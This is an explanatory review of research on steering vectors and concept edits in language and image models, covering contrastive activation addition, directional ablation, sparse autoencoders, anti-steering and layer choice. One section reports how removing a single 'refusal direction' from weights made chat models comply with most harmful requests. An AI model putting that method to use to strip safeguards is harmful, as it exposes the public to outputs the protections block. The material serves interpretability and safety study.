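# Failed steering vectors and concept edits, and the assumptions they break

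## How steering vectors and concept edits work, and what they assume

A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a neural network's internal activations while it runs, to change how it behaves. A concept edit removes or alters one concept inside a model, such as an artist's style in an image generator or a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Steering appeals to researchers because a vector usually takes no more than a few hundred examples to make, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and can be applied at any strength.

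Both techniques also fail often. Some vectors have no effect, some have the opposite of the intended effect, and some work as intended but damage something else. Every vector and every edit relies on several assumptions about how a network stores a concept and how it uses that concept afterwards. Studying failures one at a time can show which of these assumptions was false.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

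A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the input at a given layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model often used in steering research, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers (Braun 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

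Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it. Leaving out some details, one layer does this to the activation x of one token:

x̃ = x + Attn(x and the activations of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. The running total is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token. Steering is possible because adding a vector to the stream after one layer, such as layer 13, changes the input of every later layer.

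### Adding a vector

The steering equation is short:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the coefficient that sets the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction.

The most common recipe for v is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They took multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite. Each question went through the model twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and they recorded the activation at the letter. The vector is the average difference over N questions:

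v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

The two versions of a question differ by a single letter, so the subtraction ought to cancel everything except the behaviour.

Suppose each activation has just two numbers. Three examples with a behaviour have the activations (4, 5), (5, 4) and (6, 6), and their paired examples without it have (0, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). The means are (5, 5) and (1, 2), so the difference between them is v = (4, 3). If a new input has the activation h = (3, 1), adding αv changes it to (7, 4) when α = 1 and to (−1, −2) when α = −1.

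Whether that push is the right size depends on each activation's position along v, which is (h·v)/(v·v), where the dot means "multiply the matching numbers and add the products". Here v·v = 25. The examples without the behaviour score 0.12, 0.56 and 0.52, and those with it score 1.24, 1.28 and 1.68. The new input starts at 0.6, close to the first group, and α = 1 moves it to 1.6, within the second group. With α = 3 it would land at 3.6, far beyond any of the examples, and the data don't show what the later layers would do there. Braun draws a similar picture, with two tidy clusters and an arrow between them, and calls it a favourable scenario.

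On real models, the method mostly shifted behaviour in the intended direction. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the 13-billion-parameter version, they measured the average probability of the behaviour-matching answer on 50 held-out questions. With steering coefficients of −1, 0 and +1, this probability was 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83 for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from humans) and 0.28, 0.35 and 0.63 for survival instinct. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it was 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered the probability it was meant to raise. Larger coefficients made the model's free-form writing worse.

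### Removing a direction

Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas removing a direction, called directional ablation, brings every activation to a score of zero along that direction. Ablation does this by subtracting however much of the direction the activation contains: h′ = h − [(h·v)/(v·v)]v. In the example, h = (3, 1) has a score of 0.6 and loses 0.6 × (4, 3), which leaves (0.6, −0.8). But the examples without the behaviour have an average score of 0.4, so ablation moves h past the level that is normal when the behaviour is absent. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that this is a general problem, because a behaviour's normal level in a network is rarely zero and typical activations often lie far from the origin. The paper's correction adds back the average level of the examples without the behaviour, which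 here gives (2.2, 0.4). In Hermes Eagle, a recurrent language model, plain ablation produced strings of digits and word fragments, while the corrected version produced fluent text.

Adding a direction shows whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing it gives evidence on whether the model needs it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* to judge how good a steering direction is. Many steering papers report only the test for sufficiency.

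### The refusal direction, a case that worked

The best-known direction to pass both tests controls refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, which gave a candidate vector for every layer at each of the last few token positions of the prompt. They kept the candidate that did best on a separate validation set at stopping refusal when removed, causing refusal when added, and otherwise changing little.

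Removing that one direction at all layers made the models comply with harmful requests they had nearly always refused, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers then edited the weights to remove the direction, so that no part of the model could write along it, and tested the edited models on a standard set of 159 harmful requests. The share of requests that got past refusal rose from 7 to 79 percent in Qwen 7B. In Llama 2 7B, it rose from zero to 23 percent with the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and reached 80 percent without one.

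The damage elsewhere was small. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than one percent on average, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on a set of school mathematics problems. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because some of its questions, such as those on conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to the kind that models refuse. They present their work as proof that such a direction exists, but leave open whether it represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

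Later work supports this result but narrows its scope. Wang and colleagues confirmed in two newer models that one direction controls the refusal of harmful requests. They then told the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions, and tried to remove that kind of refusal, but even five directions at once were not enough. In Llama 3.1 8B the removal barely worked, and in Qwen2.5 3B it changed the refusals but also made the answers incoherent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct. Steering with them nevertheless led to one shared trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much.

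Refusal of harmful requests is therefore about the best case for steering, and steering other targets has more side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on up to 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Several steering methods made a concept show up more strongly than a written prompt did, but all of these had more side effects than the prompt. On the larger model, one method gained 1.30 points on a two-point scale of how clearly the concept appeared, and lost an average of 0.12 on the normalised measures of everything else. Stronger steering generally came with more damage.

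### Features from a sparse autoencoder

While CAA looks for the direction of a chosen behaviour, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole dictionary of directions from the activations, which researchers label afterwards. SAEs are motivated by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts in an activation than the activation has numbers, so that concepts overlap. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. In the notation of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), an encoder computes z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), a long list that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each position in z is one SAE feature. Its value measures how active the feature is on a given input, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that a researcher adds to steer with it. The encoder therefore detects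 the feature, while the decoder provides the direction for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, made the encoder and decoder share weights, partly on the expectation that the direction that detects a feature and the one that defines it should be nearly the same. A famous success is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Anthropic reported that the feature responded to the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek and in pictures. When Anthropic turned the feature up in a version of the model called *Golden Gate Claude*, the answers began to focus on the bridge.

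### Erasing a concept from an image model

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a second network removes the noise over many small steps, each time estimating which part of the current picture is noise and subtracting some of it. At every step, cross-attention layers let each region of the picture draw on the prompt's vectors, which is how the word "horse" leads to a picture of a horse. These models learn from image collections too large to filter thoroughly, so they can reproduce copyrighted styles, recognisable people and explicit material. Concept erasure means changing an image model, or how it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept but can still produce everything else. *VisualErase* (2026) describes many methods as redirecting prompts about the unwanted concept toward another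 concept. Early methods weakened the model's response to the target prompt or altered the cross-attention layers, and others calculate the new weights directly from a formula. All of these methods work on the link between words and picture.

### The hypothesis underneath, and eight assumptions

The justification for steering is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In the version given in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. If this is right, adding a scaled concept vector αv to an activation only adds more of that concept.

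The linear representation hypothesis is popular but loosely defined. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022, and found that a large share of the literature treats it as a working assumption. They distinguish a strong version, that all concepts are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which contradicts the strong version. The weak version is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of linearity should specify the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. Whether a concept appears linear can depend on exactly how it is defined. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout distinguished black pieces from white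 with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but distinguished "mine" from "yours" with 99 percent accuracy.

Their other distinction, which matters more for steering, is between representing a concept and using that representation. A network may represent a concept linearly, so that a simple readout can find it, without using that representation to produce its output. The theory is also incomplete here, because the main mathematical results cover only the last layer, while experiments keep finding that steering works best in the middle layers. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues, in effect, that steering doesn't need the full theory, because approximate linear structure is common and stable enough for it to work across many concepts and models. The refusal direction is good evidence for that view. But steering can still fail in many ways when the structure is only approximate, so it helps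 to split the general hypothesis into the separate assumptions that a particular vector or edit depends on.

| Assumption | What has to be true | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | Examples with and without the concept lie clearly apart along the steering direction. | One push moves some inputs as intended and leaves others unchanged or sends them the wrong way. |
| Right site | The chosen layer and token position are where the concept can be acted on. | The push lands where it makes no difference to the output, or turns the output into nonsense. |
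| Detection implies control | A direction that is active when a concept is present will also produce it when amplified. | A reliable detector of the concept turns out to be useless for steering. |
| Independence | Moving one concept leaves the others where they were. | The vector drags other behaviours along, a condition known as entanglement. |
| Transfer | A vector keeps its meaning in settings unlike the one it was made from. | A vector that passes its own test set fails on other kinds of input. |
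| Linearity | More of a vector gives more of the same effect, and the effects of two vectors add up. | A higher coefficient brings out a different behaviour, or two vectors spoil each other. |
| Passivity | The rest of the model carries the push forward without correcting it. | Later layers or later words cancel the effect. |
| Completeness | An edit closes every route to the concept, not only the route that was edited. | The concept comes back by a route that the edit left open. |

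Three of these assumptions resemble properties that Braun calls idealised, though under other names (universality for transfer, scalability for linearity, disentanglement for independence). Researchers test some of the eight routinely and others hardly at all. They routinely search for the right layer, and they need to, because the best layer for the refusal direction was about a quarter of the way up Llama 2 70B but more than three quarters of the way up Qwen 72B. They pay less attention to token position. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed in three models and changed only which activations the vector came from, which substantially changed how well steering worked. The strongest vectors came from positions where the model was just about to start or continue the behaviour.

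The arithmetic in the small example above is enough to establish separability. Independence is harder to establish because there are many other concepts to check. In that example, if an unrelated concept lay along (0, 1), the vector (4, 3) would raise it by 3 for each increase of 1 in α. A test that measured only the intended behaviour would miss this.

### Five kinds of failure

A vector has *no effect* when the steered model behaves like the unsteered one. An *opposite effect*, or anti-steering, is a change in the wrong direction on a given input, which can happen even when the average effect across inputs looks good. A *side effect* is an unwanted change in something other than the target, such as weaker refusals or broken grammar, whether or not the target changed as planned. *Failure in a new setting* means that a vector works on the kind of input it came from but not on another. The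 *return of an erased concept* happens with edits, when the model passes the test that followed the edit but later produces the concept anyway, perhaps because someone worded the prompt differently. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes erased concepts returning under prompts that resemble the erased one or that an adversary has designed.

The same kind of failure can come from different broken assumptions. A vector may have no effect because it is applied at the wrong layer, because its direction can be used to detect the concept but not to change the model's behavior, or because later layers counteract it. Distinguishing these causes requires an experiment that varies one and holds the others fixed, and not every published report of a failure includes one.

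The following sections cover nine groups of failures, all measured in published experiments. This selection favours open models, because outsiders can access their activations, and it does not show how often steering fails overall.

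## Persona vectors that push some inputs the wrong way

Early steering papers mostly reported averages over a test set, which can hide inputs that the vector pushes the wrong way (anti-steering). In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure the effect on each input separately. They used CAA to make vectors for personality traits and attitudes, and for several of these, the vector moved almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction.

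### Steering measured one question at a time

Tan and colleagues took most of their 40 datasets from Model-Written Evaluations, a large set of test questions written by a language model. Each dataset covers one trait, such as narcissism, interest in science or willingness to use force for good ends. A typical question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with the options (A) No and (B) Yes. The researchers steered two models, Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21.

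Their measure starts from logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For each question they computed

m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(answer without it)

at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of that line is the steerability. If m rises by 2 each time the coefficient rises by 1, the steerability is 2. If the slope is negative, the input is anti-steered. The slope is only a rough summary, since on many inputs the points lay far from the fitted line.

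The best vector was for willingness to accept a new goal that is no more or less dangerous than the old one. Its slopes formed one cluster, well above zero. For less steerable traits, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, the slopes often formed two clusters, and in some datasets one was below zero. Other traits had a typical slope near zero, so their vectors did almost nothing. Tan and colleagues repeated their search over all layers for the ten worst datasets in each model, and the best layer stayed the same for nearly all of them, so a badly chosen layer is unlikely to explain the poor results.

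### A preference for one answer letter

The two clusters suggest that there are two kinds of question, and Tan and colleagues found a simple possible explanation. In many datasets, the slope depended on whether the answer with the behaviour was A or B, or Yes or No. Language models are already known to favour certain answer positions, which affects m before any steering. The steering bias instead affects how far m moves, so recalibrating the model's answers would not remove it. The favoured letter also varied by trait. It was B for accepting a neutral goal and A for the model's awareness of being a language model.

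Such a bias can cause anti-steering even when the average effect is positive. Suppose one unit of a vector adds 1 to m on every question through the trait itself, and also adds 2 to the logit of B relative to A. Then m rises by 3 on questions where B is the answer with the behaviour, and falls by 1 where A is. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average effect is +1, but half the inputs are anti-steered.

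The researchers had randomised the letters when they made the vectors, so any preference for a letter should have cancelled out in the average. They could not explain why one remained. In some datasets, the letters and the Yes/No wording explained much of the variation between inputs, but in others they left most of it unexplained.

### Changed prompts and other models

Tan and colleagues also made vectors under a default prompt and applied them after adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Vectors that worked under the default prompt mostly still worked. The rank correlation between the traits' steerability with and without the added instruction was 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, where 1 would mean that the traits kept the same order. But the effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen, and the vectors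 for a few traits did much worse.

Transfer tended to be poorer when the unsteered model behaved very differently under the two prompts. The correlations were modest, at −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen, but they point to a problem because people usually steer a model to make it do something it does not normally do, and the vectors were least dependable in those cases.

The same traits tended to be hard to steer in different models. Steerability in Llama and Qwen correlated at 0.769, and when the researchers added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, every pair of models correlated at 0.75 or more. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, but four models are a small sample for that claim. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other steering methods (DoLa, function vectors and task vectors) on up to 36 models, and many of the models showed no improvement or got worse.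 Those methods work differently from CAA, so both results can be right, but the model evidently matters for some kinds of steering.

### Training examples that disagree

If the dataset determines whether a vector will work, some property of its activations should predict the result. Braun looked for such a property in 36 of these datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and making each vector from 250 pairs of examples, then testing it on 500 questions. The vectors moved about a third of all test inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3 percent on the best dataset to 50 percent on the worst.

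The first sign that a vector would steer reliably was agreement among its training examples. Braun measured the cosine similarity between each training pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steered inputs.

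The steering vector is also shorter when the differences it averages point in different directions. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5, but their mean is (3, 0), with length 3, because the second numbers cancel. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The lengths of the differences varied by about the same proportion in all the datasets, so Braun attributes the poor steering to their directions.

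More data would not have helped much. Tan and colleagues had suggested that some datasets might be too small, but Braun found that vectors from 150 pairs were nearly the same as vectors from 500, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most traits. The poor vectors were therefore stable averages of differences that did not point in the same direction.

The second sign was separation. Braun projected the activations onto the line along which the steering vector points and computed the discriminability index:

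d′ = |mean with the behaviour − mean without it| / √(½ × (variance with it + variance without it))

d′ is the gap between the two groups in units of their typical spread. Datasets with a high d′ had larger effects and fewer anti-steered inputs. On the worst datasets, the two groups overlapped heavily along the steering line.

Braun then tried two standard classifiers, which can choose a different line, and these completely separated the groups even on poorly steerable datasets. This is weak evidence that the trait has a clean direction which CAA misses, because there were only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. A flat boundary can almost always split so few points in so many dimensions, whatever their labels.

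Could better training prompts rescue the poor vectors? Braun compared seven types, which combined an answer letter already filled in, an explicit instruction to show the trait, and five worked examples. The resulting vectors for a single trait pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they performed about equally well. Every type had a positive average effect, and every type moved between 29 and 43 percent of inputs the wrong way. (The test questions always used the filled-in format, which may have favoured vectors made that way.)

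A trait that was hard to steer with one type of prompt was usually hard to steer with the others. The effects on individual questions were much less consistent across prompt types, and for some pairs of types they were negatively correlated. So the trait largely determines how many inputs are pushed the wrong way, while the choice of vector affects which ones. Braun and colleagues similarly concluded in a workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

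### The same gap with a different spread

Two invented traits can show why spread matters even though steering only moves activations by the distance between the two means. For both traits, examples without the trait average 0 along the steering vector and examples with it average 4, so the two steering vectors are equally long. Suppose that positions along the vector follow a bell curve and that the model's answer switches at the midpoint, 2.

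| | Trait A | Trait B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the means | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 1 | 4 |
| d′ | 4 | 1 |
| Squared gap divided by the sum of the variances | 8 | 0.5 |
| Examples without the trait that start beyond the midpoint | 2% | 31% |
| The same examples beyond the midpoint after adding the vector | 98% | 69% |

Adding the vector once changes the answer on 95 percent of the examples for trait A but only 38 percent for trait B. Some of the trait B examples start so far from the threshold that moving them by 4 doesn't get them across it, and others were already past it.

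But none of the examples moves backwards. If the answer depended only on the position along this line, a push could be too weak for some inputs, yet it could not reverse any of them. The same holds more generally for a small push, whose effect on an input x is roughly

change in m ≈ α × g(x)·v

where g(x) lists how much m rises for a small increase in each number of the activation. If g were the same for every input, the vector would move all of them in the same direction. Anti-steering on only some inputs therefore means that g differs between inputs, or that the push is too large for this approximation. In the example with answer letters, g pointed towards B on half the questions and towards A on the other half. Overlap between the groups is a warning of this trouble, because it suggests that the position along v does not settle how the model reads an input and that other features must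 matter. Overlap can't produce the reversal alone.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

The fourth row of the table is a one-dimensional version of the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use to predict steerability. Their full formula is

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here ‖v‖² is the squared length of the steering vector, and Tr Σ⁺ is the variance of the examples with the behaviour, summed over every number in the activation. Tr Σ⁻ is the same sum for the examples without it. In one dimension, the SNR equals half of d′ squared. In a real model, the SNR can differ from this value because it counts spread in every direction, while d′ counts only spread along the steering vector.

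Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 26 datasets on personas, five on truthfulness and seven on safety, and treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation. The SNR correlated with steerability at r = 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in the individual models. The correlation was still 0.74 after they removed differences between datasets, and also after they removed differences between layers. Agreement among the activation differences, Braun's first sign, correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

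This extends the link between separation and steering well beyond Llama 2, but it has two weaknesses. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the slope of the average m, so they did not count the anti-steered inputs. Some of the correlation may also come from the vector's length. The slope is the effect of one unit of the vector, which is a bigger push when the vector is longer. Since the length is also in the numerator of the SNR, a long vector would tend to raise both the slope and the SNR even if separation had no influence.

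They checked the two halves of the ratio separately on the persona datasets, and the full ratio predicted steerability better in every model except Qwen 3 4B. So length probably doesn't fully explain the result. Braun's correlation with the share of anti-steered inputs is less open to this objection, because making a vector longer does not change the direction of a small effect.

To find out what the SNR detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a dictionary of known directions. One direction carried the difference between the two groups, and the rest served as noise. They ran CAA 6,000 times, on 400 pairs each time. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the resulting vector matched the true direction. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of noise directions active at once, and −0.01 with the greatest overlap between any two directions. On this evidence,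 a low SNR is a sign that CAA has found the wrong direction, but it is almost useless for judging how crowded the dictionary is.

The artificial data were easier than real data in one respect, because the noise had the same distribution in both groups. Sampling error was therefore the only obstacle, and with enough pairs the noise would have cancelled and left the right direction. In Braun's experiments, the vectors had already settled by 250 pairs, but the bad ones were still bad. A confound that differs systematically between the groups, which the artificial data lacked, can produce a vector that is stable but wrong.

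### A study of 50 behaviours that found no relation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reached the opposite conclusion after steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing in capitals, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. The correlation between separation and steering performance was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that simple statistics of a vector don't predict whether it will work.

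It is unclear exactly what they measured, because they describe separation in two ways. They first define it as the mean difference in activations between positive and negative examples. When they list their statistical tests, they describe it as the difference in trait expression between those examples, which would be a difference between scores for text. That would measure how strongly the training prompts brought out the behaviour, not the geometry of the activations. They did not divide by the spread under either definition, so traits A and B in the table above would have had the same separation.

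Noise is another reason to distrust the raw gap. The average of n noisy differences has an expected squared length of ‖v‖² + S/n, where v is the true mean difference and S is the total variance of the differences. With few examples, noise alone makes the vector longer. Bas and Novak's results are consistent with this, since the raw difference shrank and steering improved as they added training examples.

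The missing division could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's check, dividing by the spread helped in five of the six models but not in the sixth. It is therefore not obvious that using the raw gap instead of the ratio would reduce a correlation of 0.76 to zero.

Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score the steered model's free-form answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. The score measures the final level of the trait rather than the change, so a trait the model already shows can score highly even if the vector does little. Steering averaged 90.8 for personality traits and 51.4 for public figures, while ordinary prompting scored 87.9 and 89.1. Imitating a physicist requires knowledge that a general push towards a persona may not supply, even when the examples are well separated.

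Steering strength is another complication, because Bas and Novak used coefficients from 1 to 20, far above the 1.5 at which Tan and colleagues stopped. As the coefficient increased, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence dropped steadily. A longer vector passes the peak at a lower coefficient. Extra length makes the slope steeper on the multiple-choice tests, but it can ruin free-text answers at high coefficients. If the averages Bas and Novak compared included those high coefficients, the harm from long vectors could have hidden a real benefit from separation.

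The study tested neither d′ nor the SNR, so it does not refute the results on them. It does limit what those results establish, because Braun, and Bhattarai and Alhanai, predicted shifts between two answer options, and the same measures may not predict the quality of a steered conversation.

### Directions in which the model overreacts

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of anti-steering in the layers after the push rather than in the training examples. They start with a loss L(v) that is low when the steered model gives a high probability to a word that begins the desired behaviour. For positive sentiment the word could be "Great", and for refusal it is "I", as in "I can't help with that".

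The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector:

H = ∇²L(v)

The first derivative of the loss in some direction is its slope, and the second derivative is its curvature, or how fast the slope changes. Where the curvature is high, a push that lowers the loss at one point can raise it a short distance further on. Azizi and colleagues show mathematically that the most curved directions are largely those in which the later layers amplify a push into the largest changes in the logits. They argue that this amplification varies from input to input, which would make the effect of pushing along these directions erratic. In the terms used above, g(x) would change a lot between inputs.

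They call the 15 most curved directions sharp. Only 1 to 5 percent of a CAA vector's squared length lay along them, but that small share can still account for most of the curvature. For example, if 3 percent of the squared length lies in directions with a curvature of 100 and the other 97 percent in directions with a curvature of 1, the sharp part contributes 0.03 × 100 = 3 and the rest contributes 0.97. The sharp part then makes up about three quarters of the total.

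The correction is to subtract the sharp part:

v(cleaned) = v − Σ (v·eᵢ)eᵢ

where e₁ to e₁₅ are the sharp directions, each of length 1. Even if the sharp part makes up 5 percent of the squared length, the cleaned vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.975 with the original.

Azizi and colleagues tested sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. Steering with the sharp part alone gave the wrong result on 53 to 100 percent of inputs, depending on the condition. In free-form text, the cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 conditions tested. Refusal improved the most. Qwen2.5 7B refused 78 percent of harmful requests without steering, but only 36 to 44 percent with a CAA vector meant to strengthen refusal. With the cleaned vector, it refused 88 to 98 percent. Reversing the sign of the bad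 vector was less effective than cleaning it. At one layer of Qwen, reversal gave 68 percent refusal and cleaning gave 98 percent.

The result in 36 of 36 conditions is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers counted an input as anti-steered whenever the undesired word was more likely than the desired one after steering. An input therefore counted as a failure if the model already preferred the undesired word, even if the vector changed nothing. Random directions had failure rates of 60 to 86 percent in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 rates for sharp directions were above that range. The researchers also scaled the sharp component back up. It had 1 to 5 percent of the original vector's squared length, or 10 to 22 percent of its length, so they applied it at roughly four to ten times its original strength.

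The word-level reversal did not always carry over to full answers either. On refusal, the sharp part made the undesired first word more likely than the desired one on nearly every input in Qwen and Llama. Yet steering with the sharp part made the same two models refuse 95 to 97 of 100 safe questions that looked dangerous. At high strength, this steering mostly produced incoherent text. Azizi and colleagues conclude that sharp directions act as noise, which fits these results better than the idea that they encode the opposite behaviour.

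The improvement after cleaning is the stronger evidence, and it held in all ten sycophancy conditions when they repeated them with 200 prompts instead of 50. However, they made each CAA vector from only 20 pairs, while Braun's vectors for most traits needed 100 or more to stabilize, so some of the original vectors may have been poor because of noise that more pairs would have removed.

### Whether curvature replaces separability

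The separability account describes where the examples lie before the push, and the curvature account describes how the later layers respond to it. Overlap between the groups explains why a single push suits some inputs better than others, but for its effect to reverse, the later layers' response must vary between inputs. Curvature offers a reason for that variation, but it doesn't explain why CAA vectors are so much more reliable for some traits than for others, which separability does.

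Sharp directions and disagreement among the training examples may partly be the same fault. Azizi and colleagues suggest that sharp directions pick up surface features of an input, such as its wording and format. The answer letters that Tan and colleagues found are one such feature, and Braun treats the letter bias as a case of training differences that disagree. A surface feature in the vector could both lower the agreement among the examples and add a component to which the model is too sensitive.

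However, sharp directions are not simply the directions in which activations vary most. In one condition, Azizi and colleagues found that the sharp directions overlapped with the 15 directions of greatest variance in ordinary text about as much as random directions would. Removing the high-variance directions from the vector made steering worse, but removing the sharp ones did not. The comparison used encyclopedia articles rather than the contrasting examples, so it does not settle whether sharp directions contribute to the spread that lowers d′.

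Cleaning shows that separability is probably not sufficient. The cleaned vector points almost the same way as the original, so both should usually separate the two groups of examples about equally well. Yet the two vectors produced very different refusal rates. A direct test would be to compute d′ for Braun's 36 persona vectors, remove their sharp parts and count the anti-steered inputs again. If the count fell sharply while d′ stayed the same, the later layers would be responsible for much of the anti-steering. If the count hardly changed, the rest of the vector would be causing most of it.

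## Steering at the wrong layer

A badly chosen layer probably did not cause the worst results that Tan and colleagues found, but on other tasks the layer determines whether a vector has any effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposed a test that needs little compute and can be run before steering to predict whether a concept can be steered and at which layer. The test works well on the tasks Billa built for it, but it does not work for every kind of behaviour.

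### Reading an answer before the last layer

Billa's test uses the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally computes scores for the next token only from its final activation, which it rescales and multiplies by a fixed matrix called the unembedding, W_U. The logit lens applies the same steps to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model ended there.

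Billa used prompts whose correct answer is a single token, such as "Paris is the capital of". The linear accessibility of a group of such prompts at a given layer is

A_lin = share of prompts where the top-scoring token in W_U · Norm(h) is the correct answer

Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, has about 256,000 tokens to choose from, so guessing would score almost zero.

A low A_lin can mean that the model has not yet computed the answer, or that the activation contains the answer in a form that the unembedding does not convert into the right token. To distinguish these cases, Billa trained a small nonlinear network at each layer to adjust the activation before applying the lens. A_mlp is the accuracy after this adjustment, and the probe gap is A_mlp − A_lin. For arithmetic prompts at layer 18, A_mlp was 0.88 and A_lin was zero, so the gap was 0.88. By layer 23, the gap had shrunk to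 0.20 because A_lin had risen to 0.69.

### Five kinds of fact in Gemma 2 2B

Billa tested arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word forms and opposites, and analogies. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0. For all five families, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

The steering vectors followed a similar pattern. For each family, Billa chose one answer, such as "Spanish" or "November", and subtracted the mean activation on the other prompts from the mean on prompts with that answer. Adding this vector to the other prompts at layer 13, the middle of the network, raised the probability of the chosen answer by at most 0.6 percentage points. Adding it at the layer with the highest A_lin raised that probability by 16 to 39 points in four families. The exception was geography, where the gain was 0.3 points because A_lin peaked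 at the last layer, where the lens is unreliable in this model. When Billa excluded that layer, the layer with the highest A_lin was the best one for geography too.

In another experiment, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 22 made Gemma complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 did not change the completion.

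Billa writes that A_mlp was above 0.7 for all five families at layer 15, which would mean the facts were already present where steering failed. The paper's tables support this for only three families. For word forms and analogies, A_mlp did not exceed 0.65 at any layer, and it passed 0.5 only at layers 19 and 20. Steering these two families at layer 15 may have failed because the model had not yet computed the answer.

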